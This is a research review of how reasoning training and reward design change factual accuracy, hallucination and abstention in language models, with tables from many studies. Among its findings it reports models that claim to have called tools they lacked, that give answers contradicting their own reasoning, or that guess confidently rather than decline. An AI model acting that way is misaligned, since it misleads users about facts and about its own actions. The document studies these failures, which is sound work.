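Yao and colleagues tested every model on SimpleQA and on 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an older and much easier set. They left out the Wikipedia passages that normally come with TriviaQA questions, so the models had to answer from memory. Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the study, graded both sets using SimpleQA's grading instructions. This replaced TriviaQA's usual scoring, which accepts only an exact match. For example, one TriviaQA question asks which country the Malaysian town of Limbang divides in two, and the listed answer is "Abode of Peace". Exact matching would give no credit for "Brunei", the country's usual name.

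The models learned to reason in three ways. Four first imitated long written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is how most companies make their flagship reasoning models. Three went through reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. Developers mostly use models of this kind to produce reasoning examples for training other models. The remaining five had only the imitation stage, usually by distillation from a larger model, which is common for small models because it costs much less than reinforcement learning.

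The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after reasoning training.

| Route | Before | After | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
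| | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation alone | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
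| | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

The model trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning was more accurate in all four pairs. Three of the four gains on SimpleQA are a point or less, which is close to the sampling error, but the TriviaQA gains of 2.2 to 4.0 points are too large to be due to chance.

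Reinforcement learning alone mostly lowered accuracy. MiMo-7B lost two-thirds of its right answers on TriviaQA, and the one gain, DeepMath-Zero's 0.6 points on SimpleQA, is within sampling error. Distillation had mixed effects on the individual tests, but the average score across the two tests fell in all five pairs. The drop ranged from 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B to 9.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B (from 35.2% to 25.6%).

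### How well the pairs match

The pairs differ in more than the training route, so we can't conclude from them that imitation followed by reinforcement learning helps factual recall or that either stage alone hurts it.

Of the four pairs that improved, only GLM-4 32B compares a reasoning model with its base model. DeepSeek made R1 from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which was too expensive for Yao and colleagues to run. They used the instruction-tuned version instead, which DeepSeek had already trained to follow requests and hold a conversation. They also used an instruction-tuned version for GLM-4 9B because its developer hadn't released the base model. The Qwen3-32B comparison switches thinking on and off in one finished model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

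Most of the pairs that got worse, by contrast, start from base models. If instruction tuning itself makes a model less factual, a reasoning model would look better beside an instruction-tuned model than beside a base model. Li and Ng give some reason to suspect that it does. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B did better than the instruction-tuned version on all three of their hallucination tests, by between 1.5 and 9.6 points. The GLM-4 32B pair doesn't have this problem and still improved, but it is a single pair.

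Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that the twelve models also differ in their training data, rewards and optimization methods. Yao and colleagues accept much of this. They couldn't afford to train the models themselves, and they call for studies that control these factors.

### The effect of size in the same results

The two Llama pairs are the most useful for comparing size with reasoning training, because DeepSeek distilled R1 into both sizes. On SimpleQA, the original 8-billion-parameter model got 7.2% right and the 70-billion-parameter model 21.9%, a gap of 14.7 points. Distillation lowered the small model's score by 3.3 points and the large model's by 5.0. Size therefore mattered about three to four times as much as reasoning training for the rare facts that SimpleQA tests.

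On TriviaQA, distillation lowered the 8B Llama model's score by 16 points but did not lower the 70B model's, so the gap between them grew from 11 points to 28. The two Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek distilled show a weaker version of this pattern. Their average accuracy fell by 2.8 points at 14B and 1.7 at 32B. A small model may therefore lose more than a large one when it imitates the same teacher.

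This complicates the size explanation for o4-mini. A small reasoning model can have low accuracy because it lacked the capacity to store the facts, or because its training made it worse at producing facts it had stored. The distilled Llama 8B seems to have both problems.

The size comparison is also imperfect because Llama 3.3 is a later release than Llama 3.1, and because accuracy doesn't always rise with size among the Qwen2.5 base models. The 14B model did no better than the 7B on SimpleQA, and the 32B did no better than the 14B on TriviaQA.

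### Repeated errors and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues looked for two faults in the reasoning behind wrong answers. In what they call flaw repetition, a model keeps restating the same mistaken idea in slightly different words. In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the reasoning. For instance, when they asked a distilled Qwen model which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers, its reasoning settled on Freddie Keppard, with a remark that it wasn't entirely confident. It then answered, with no sign of doubt, that the founder was Fred Hager. (The study gives Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

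Among wrong TriviaQA answers, repetition appeared in 5.8% from GLM-4-Z1-32B, 14.7% from DeepMath-Zero and 17.9% from a distilled Qwen model. Mismatches were rarer, at 1.0%, 4.3% and 1.7% respectively.

These two faults can't explain the whole fall in accuracy. DeepMath-Zero failed to answer 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so the faults affected at most about 12% of all questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those correctly, the faults would explain only about 12 of the 20 points it lost.

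A false statement in the reasoning is associated with a wrong answer even if the statement isn't repeated. On a verified version of SimpleQA, *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that chains of thought containing a false fact led to a right answer 26.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% for chains without one. Part of this gap may arise because harder questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer.

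The faults also don't show that the models had forgotten anything. Yao and colleagues measured how far training had moved each model's parameters. Those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which gained accuracy, had moved almost 300 times as far as those of DeepMath-Zero, which lost more than a third of its right answers on TriviaQA. The small changes to DeepMath-Zero seem unlikely to have erased that many facts, so it probably still stored many of them but no longer produced them when asked.

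### Did the models lose their sense of uncertainty?

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the models' confidence still matched their accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They used this measure to calculate each model's calibration error.

| Model | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|
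| GLM-4-Z1-32B (imitation, then reinforcement learning) | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement learning alone) | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (distillation alone) | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B (distillation alone) | 0.110 | 0.183 |

GLM-4's calibration improved with training and the other models' got worse, but GLM-4 also started with the largest error. After training, it was only slightly better calibrated than the distilled Qwen2.5 model.

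Yao and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning alone or distillation alone partly destroys the uncertainty information inside a model. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal state at the end of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. They reported that the probe's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 47.2% for Llama 8B and from 53.9% to 15.5% for MiMo-7B.

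These figures don't support the conclusion. Nine of the ten probe accuracies in the paper are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, so they look like a copying error. An accuracy of 15.5% also makes little sense for a probe that chooses between two options. MiMo-7B got 84.5% of the questions wrong after training, so a probe that always predicted that the model's answer was wrong would have been right about 84.5% of the time.

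*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to say when a problem is unsolvable, which suggests that reasoning training doesn't remove the ability to recognize such problems.

### Why lower accuracy does not mean more guessing

Yao and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy as a rise in hallucination, but a model can also lose accuracy by declining to answer more often. Their grading instructions include a "not attempted" category, so the grader could have recorded abstentions, but they published only the share of right answers. Readers can't calculate the guessing rate without the share of wrong answers.

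The share of SimpleQA questions without a correct answer, for example, was 96.1% for the distilled Llama 8B, up from 92.8% for the original. The distilled model gave slightly more false answers than the original if it attempted every question, but far fewer if it declined half of them. Some responses were failures but not false answers, because they contained no answer. In the study's example of flaw repetition, DeepMath-Zero repeated a line of dialogue until it ran out of space.

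The study shows that reasoning training can raise or lower the number of facts a model produces. Because this is evidence only about accuracy, it can't show whether the training makes a model guess.

### Li and Ng's six pairs

Li and Ng compared twelve models in six pairs and reported that the reasoning model did worse in every pair. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and four distilled models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The comparison models were DeepSeek-V3 and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.

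The study used three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, and a second model judges whether each answer is truthful. HalluQA does the same with 450 questions in Chinese. In the part of HaluEval used, the model must choose the factually correct answer from two candidates for each of 10,000 questions.

The table gives the percentage of truthful answers on TruthfulQA and HalluQA and the percentage of correct choices on HaluEval. It also includes GPT-4o and o1, which Li and Ng tested later and which weren't among the six pairs.

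| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

Scores drop sharply for the small distilled models, but some of the scores are suspicious. Random guessing would score 50% on HaluEval, so a model that scores 11.6% must either pick false answers more often than true ones or often fail to give a scorable answer. The prompt required a final answer inside special tags, and a distilled model that ignored the tags or never finished reasoning would probably have lost credit. The Qwen 7B pair is also poorly matched, because DeepSeek built the distilled model from a math-specialized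 version of Qwen2.5.

o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. This agrees with OpenAI's own figures from December 2024, and it contradicts a general rule that reasoning models hallucinate more.

Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval cases that DeepSeek-V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from a false step in its reasoning. The next most common problem was an answer that didn't follow from correct reasoning, as in Yao and colleagues' mismatches. In other cases R1 reached the right answer, then kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. The sample leaves out cases that V3 got wrong and R1 got right, so it can't show whether reasoning did more harm than good.

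### Why the two studies disagree about DeepSeek-R1

Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1, with opposite results. R1 was more accurate than V3 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA but less truthful on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by two members of Yao's team, still describes the disagreement as unresolved.

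The results can all be correct, because the tests measure different things. Yao and colleagues counted only right answers on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, so a model could score higher by recalling more or by guessing more. On TruthfulQA, a non-committal reply counts as truthful, so a model that stops hedging can lose points even if it knows as much as before. A reasoning model that recalled a little more and declined to answer much less often would score higher on Yao and colleagues' tests and lower on TruthfulQA.

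This doesn't explain HaluEval, where the model has to choose between two answers. R1 scored 51.8%, close to the 50% expected from random choice, even though it answers 79% of TriviaQA questions correctly from memory. Its reasoning may lead it to choose plausible false answers, or the prompt may not have suited it. Settling whether R1 guesses more than V3 would require both models' rates of right, wrong and declined answers on the same questions, which neither study published.

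### Abstention before and after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention directly. It combined 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer as asked. Some have no known answer, such as one asking which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false assumption, such as one asking when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. The rest are subjective, out of date or missing essential information. The researchers made more of the last kind by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

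The main measure is abstention recall, the share of such questions on which the model abstained. Asking for clarification or pointing out the false assumption counts as abstaining. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The collections also include ordinary questions, which show whether a model has become too cautious. Most models rarely abstained on those.

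The team compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. R1-Distill-Llama-70B is one of the distilled models in Yao and colleagues' study, and s1.1 is a version of Qwen2.5-32B that also learned to reason from worked examples. The team also tested Tülu 3, a series whose developer released a copy after each stage of training, including copies from just before and just after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

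| Comparison | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before → after reinforcement learning | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.51 |
| Tülu 3 70B, before → after reinforcement learning | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.66 |

Kirichenko and colleagues summarize the first two comparisons as a 24% drop in abstention. This is an average drop of 24 percentage points, or about a third of the models' starting level. Accuracy on answerable questions also rose, so the training hadn't simply damaged the models.

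These are the before-and-after results that best fit the guessing explanation. The Llama 70B pair is especially helpful because Yao and colleagues tested its factual recall. After distillation, the model's accuracy rose by 1 point on TriviaQA and fell by 5 on SimpleQA, while its abstention recall fell by 20 points. The main change was in its willingness to answer, although the two studies used different questions.

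The reward may not be the direct cause, however. Both models with large drops in abstention learned by imitation. The Tülu models, which give the cleanest before-and-after test of a reward for correct answers, lost only 1 or 2 points during reinforcement learning. Perhaps R1 picked up a habit of always finishing with an answer during its own reinforcement learning, and the distilled Llama copied it. Tülu's reinforcement learning might also have been too limited to produce the same habit.

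The test procedure may have added to the drop. When the two reasoning models reached their limit of about 4,000 tokens of thinking, the team stopped them and added the words "Final Answer" to prompt a reply. That cue could easily discourage "I don't know", and the instruction-tuned models didn't receive it.

In one problem, the team had removed the length of a sliding ladder and asked how fast its top was falling. s1.1's reasoning mentioned the missing length several times and tried lengths that might produce one of the four options, but its final answer gave an option without mentioning that the length was missing. Across the reasoning models, doubt appeared more often in the chains of thought than in the answers. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on mathematics and science but didn't make it abstain more, and on one set it abstained less. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks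 answers against a defined world, found that GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases both with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that size has almost no effect on abstention. Among Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models, recall was 0.66 at 8B, 0.64 at 70B and 0.68 at 405B. But in their Tülu results, the 70B model was 15 points ahead of the 8B after the same stages of training. Whether a smaller model abstains less may therefore depend on how its developer trained it.

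The main limitation of using AbstentionBench to explain o4-mini's hallucinations is that nobody could properly answer most of its questions. To abstain on them, a model has to detect a flaw in the question. SimpleQA and PersonQA questions are answerable, so to abstain there, a model has to detect that it lacks the fact.

### Comparisons from 2026

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) came closer to testing rare facts. They built more than 60,000 names for things that don't exist by recombining parts of real names, and discarded any that appeared in more than 2 trillion tokens of text. They asked models questions such as where the "Battle for Wagner" took place, and counted every reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination. A model's abstention rate on invented names correlated strongly with its rate on rare real names (0.76), but only weakly with its rate on common ones (0.32). Invented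 names are therefore a reasonable substitute for rare facts.

Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models hallucinate more. They tested models on four types of question about invented events, works and other named entities. On average, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B failed to abstain 49% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 51% at its low reasoning setting, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5 7B and 5% for Llama 3.1 8B. But these models aren't versions of the same base model with and without reasoning training, and Gemma 3 12B, which they class as non-reasoning, reached 74%. They also class Qwen3 8B as non-reasoning, although it has had reasoning training, and its rate was only 13%. At the medium setting, gpt-oss-20b's rate fell to 42%, so more thinking seems to have helped it abstain.

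In their results, larger models were sometimes worse than smaller ones at noticing what they didn't know. On the same questions, the rate for Qwen3 fell steadily from 27% at 1.7B to 10% at 14B, then rose back to 27% at 32B. For Llama 3, it rose from 5% at 8B to 21% at 70B. Some of the most cautious models, including Llama 3 8B, also abstained more often on real, common things, so part of their advantage is a general reluctance to answer.

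The jump in the Qwen3 series coincides with a change in training. According to Yao and colleagues, Alibaba distilled the Qwen3 models below 32B from stronger ones, but trained the 32B model by imitation and then reinforcement learning. This second method was associated with higher accuracy in their study and is associated with more invented answers here, as one would expect if reinforcement learning made the model more likely to guess. However, the larger Llama 3 model also invented more answers than the smaller one, and neither had reasoning training.

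Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a comparison in which one specified change made a model better at reasoning and less reliable on facts while everything else stayed the same. They found none. They stress that this leaves the question open and doesn't show reasoning training is harmless.

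## Training experiments that change the reward

Researchers can learn most about a reward by training copies of one model with different rewards, which keeps the model's size and pretraining fixed. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) came close to this design in mathematics.

They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A right answer earned 1 point, and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0.

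### Unanswerable mathematics

Song and colleagues then tested the models on questions that have no answer. These were 600 mathematical word problems, 246 competition problems that o3-mini had altered to make them unsolvable, and 1,032 factual questions from the SelfAware set, such as where all aliens are located. After training, refusals fell for every model on every set, by more than 80% in some cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

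In a second version of the training, one problem in ten was unanswerable, and only "I don't know" earned the point on those. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after ordinary training and after this mixed training.

| Model | Word problems | Altered competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.35 |
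| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.09 → 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.01 → 0.70 |

The three larger models recovered, usually losing 5 points of accuracy or less on solvable mathematics problems, though the loss reached 10 points on one set of 40 competition problems. The 1.5B model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

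This is good evidence that rewarding only right answers can train a model to stop abstaining. The instruction in every prompt probably strengthened the effect, because it led the model to produce abstentions that training could then discourage. Ordinary mathematics training doesn't include such an instruction, so it may discourage abstention less.

The recovery on factual questions is harder to interpret. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but all five of their answerable test sets were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question, including easy ones, would have done just as well on their tests. Questions about aliens don't test knowledge of rare facts either, because nobody knows the answers and a model can learn to spot such questions from their wording.

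### From mathematics to missing tools

If reasoning training made o4-mini guess when asked about people, the habit probably had to carry over from mathematics and code. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested for such carry-over in the use of outside tools, a setting even further from mathematics.

A tool is a function that a model can call, for instance to look up the time. In the first of two tests, the user asks for a particular tool but the model has none. Asked for a restaurant's address, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the missing tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville. In the second test, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the question is about the weather. Each test has 296 questions. A response counts as a hallucination if the model invents a tool, uses the irrelevant one or makes up an answer.

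Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. As the model got better at mathematics, its hallucination rate rose on both tests. This is the best available evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics can make a model less likely to decline unrelated tasks that it can't do.

The rise was also steep when the training itself involved tools. A further experiment tried to isolate the effect of reasoning by training two copies of the model with the same data and reward. One copy had to write out its thoughts before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly.

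| Training | No tool available | Irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Tool use with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reasoning step. They may be right, but the copy that reasoned also learned far more from its training: its score rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other copy. Perhaps any model that had learned to use tools that readily would also invent them. Ruling this out would require comparing the two copies when their scores were equal. The experiment also used tool training, so it can't show whether written reasoning caused the carry-over from mathematics.

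General damage to the model is a less likely explanation. The reasoning copy's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and the copy got better at using tools that did exist.

Telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given hardly helped. Training it on pairs of good and bad responses lowered its hallucination rates to 55.8% and 71.4%, but its score on the training task fell from 0.45 to 0.34, losing about half of what it had gained.

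These tests show that models are more willing to proceed when a tool is missing, which could plausibly affect how they answer factual questions too. Like AbstentionBench, though, the tests don't measure whether a model can identify which facts it lacks, because it can discover that a tool is missing by reading its prompt.

### Two rewards on the same factual questions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, a collection of real factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. They compared two rewards. One gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which is equivalent under GRPO to the standard reward of 1 and 0. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

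The table gives averages over the four sets when the models had no documents to consult. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | none (untrained) | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | two values | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | three values | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 0.16 |
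| Llama 3.1 8B | none (untrained) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | two values | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | three values | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 0.30 |

Of the training experiments, this one bears most directly on the guessing explanation. Rewarding only right answers almost completely eliminated abstention. Roughly 15% of all questions went from declined to answered, about a third of them correctly and the rest incorrectly. Some of the additional right answers may reflect real improvement, and some may be lucky guesses.

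The three-valued reward reduced wrong answers entirely by making the models abstain more. Compared with the untrained models, Qwen's wrong-answer rate fell by 48.5 points and its accuracy by 4.1, while Llama's fell by 32.6 and 1.1. Accuracy was also lower than in the copies that learned to guess, by 10.0 points for Qwen and 5.7 for Llama.

With model size fixed, changing the reward lowered the guessing rate from near 1.00 to below 0.33. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's rate was near 1.00 and gpt-5-thinking-mini's was 0.33. A change in reward alone could therefore produce a difference as large as the one between these two models, though the experiments don't show how OpenAI trained either of them.

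Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. In a version of the test where Llama could consult retrieved documents, they set it at −0.5, 0 and +0.5. As the reward rose, the share of CRAG questions the model declined went from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%, and its wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%. The first increase therefore lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, while the second reduced right answers more than wrong ones.

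Like the standard reward, fine-tuning both models to imitate correct answers eliminated abstention, and Qwen's wrong answers rose to 78.7%. A model can therefore learn to answer everything without any reward for guessing, which matters for small models that developers train by distillation. The training questions were themselves factual, so the experiment shows the effect of rewarding right answers about facts, but not how much of the same habit would come from training on mathematics.

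### Checking that the knowledge is still there

A model that declines to answer more often might also have lost some knowledge. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) checked for this by testing their models twice, once allowing them to say "I don't know" and once telling them to give a best guess.

The researchers started from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, which had already had reasoning training. During further reinforcement learning on everyday requests, a second model compared each response with web pages. The response earned 1 point if nothing in it contradicted the pages and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earned as much as a correct answer.

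On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, training cut the 8B model's wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8% of questions. After training, it declined to answer 55.2% of them, and its correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the 8B model had to guess, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. The 4B model's wrong answers fell from 82.2% to 46.6%, and its accuracy when guessing stayed at 16.4%.

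Neither model seems to have learned or forgotten much, so nearly all the improvement came from abstaining. Longer answers changed in a similar way. The 8B model's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly because it made fewer false claims, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

The experiment also used models that had already been through reasoning training. A different reward could undo much of whatever effect that training had on their willingness to abstain, without adding parameters.

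### When rewards for abstaining fail

A reward for abstention can leave a model abstaining too little or too much. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" under a fixed three-valued reward. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always earns the higher reward in these groups, so the model can stop answering before it has found any right answers to reinforce. Wei, Yang and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and none correctly.

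*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a range of rewards for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen3 4B declined to answer 41% of the questions and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, while a 2B model from IBM's Granite series declined to answer any. The same method didn't reduce hallucination on open-ended questions, mainly because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

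Stating a penalty in the prompt is a poor substitute for training. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), eleven models answered 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions, and none ever abstained.

Each trained penalty fixes a single balance between errors and abstentions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* points out that a developer who wants a different balance generally has to retrain the model. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid retraining by putting a confidence threshold t in each training prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The threshold had little effect on the model, which declined to answer too often even when errors carried no penalty.

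The second method worked better. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to state its confidence with each answer, and it received the highest reward when that confidence matched its real chance of being right. The training used only mathematics, but the model also became better at judging its answers on SimpleQA. The chance that it was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 56% to 70%. Its accuracy stayed at about 6%, which suggests that it became somewhat better at recognizing when it didn't know an answer but didn't learn more facts.

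Good habits can therefore carry over from mathematics to rare facts, and bad habits might too. But the model still judged poorly when to answer. With a cutoff of 50% confidence, it made the right choice on 54% of SimpleQA questions, up from 14%. Declining every question would have been the right choice on about 94% of them.

One result from the same experiments counts against the guessing explanation. Wu and colleagues also trained a copy of the model with the ordinary reward for right answers, and its calibration error on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Damani and colleagues found that calibration error rose slightly after similar training, but on subjects the training didn't cover. Ordinary rewards may improve a model's calibration on the kind of problem it trains on while making it more overconfident on other kinds.

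### A 3B model that explains its refusals

Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. They first trained it on worked examples, then used GRPO on a set of questions of which about 30% were unanswerable.

On unanswerable questions, declining earned 0.3 points and a correct explanation earned another 0.7. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and a refusal lost 1 point. The refusal penalty was meant to stop the model from declining every question. All versions could earn another point for correct formatting.

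The first three columns of figures below cover answerable questions, where the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares. The last column covers unanswerable questions.

| Version | Right | Declined | Wrong | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 32.4% | 9.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 68.1% |
| No penalty for refusing answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 17.7% | 82.4% |
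| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 32.0% | 4.4% |

Abstain-R1 made fewer errors than the original model on answerable questions, mainly because it answered more of them correctly. It improved on unanswerable questions by abstaining. It declined to answer more of these than DeepSeek-R1 (52.2%) or Qwen2.5 32B (56.9%), so a model doesn't need to be large to learn to abstain.

A copy trained without unanswerable questions (last row) got 10.3 points more right and 9.6 points more wrong than Abstain-R1. Compared with this copy, Abstain-R1 lost about one right answer for every wrong answer it avoided, a much worse trade than in the TruthRL experiments. The last row also exaggerates the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning, because Zhai and colleagues' reward punished refusing an answerable question more heavily than answering it wrongly.

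Some of the gain didn't require training. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the original model's refusals on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%. Refusal rates also depend heavily on how a team asks and scores its questions, so comparisons within one study are much safer than comparisons between studies. Zhai and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no extra training, declined 71.2% of SelfAware questions, while Song and colleagues' models began training with average refusal rates of at most about 20% across their three sets.

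### Rewarding true steps

Li and Ng added a reward for factually accurate reasoning. Their method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization, splits a chain of thought into sentences and uses a checking model to compare each one with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The method adds the average score to the usual point for a correct final answer.

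The method also corrects the GRPO advantage sentence by sentence. Training discourages a false sentence even if the response did well overall, and encourages a true one even if the response did badly. A model can therefore learn from a group with no right answers, which normally provides no training signal.

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers on the three tests from their comparison of twelve models, before and after training.

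| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

The models trained with the new reward lost no accuracy in mathematics. The Qwen base model's score on GSM8K rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. A copy trained on the same data with ordinary GRPO did worse on HaluEval throughout, so the new reward helped beyond the effect of the extra training.

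HaluEval offers a choice of two answers, so the models' gains on it can't come from abstaining. They must have chosen better or learned to present their choices properly. The second explanation is plausible because all three models started below chance. On TruthfulQA, they could also have gained by giving more noncommittal replies, and Li and Ng don't report how often the models declined to answer.

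Their reward encourages abstention only indirectly. A response made up of neutral sentences and "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with neutral reasoning. Abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer only when the wrong answer's reasoning contains more false sentences than true ones. A model that guessed a birthday wrong, but stated nothing false before the answer, would score no worse than if it had abstained.

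### Whether size changes the effect

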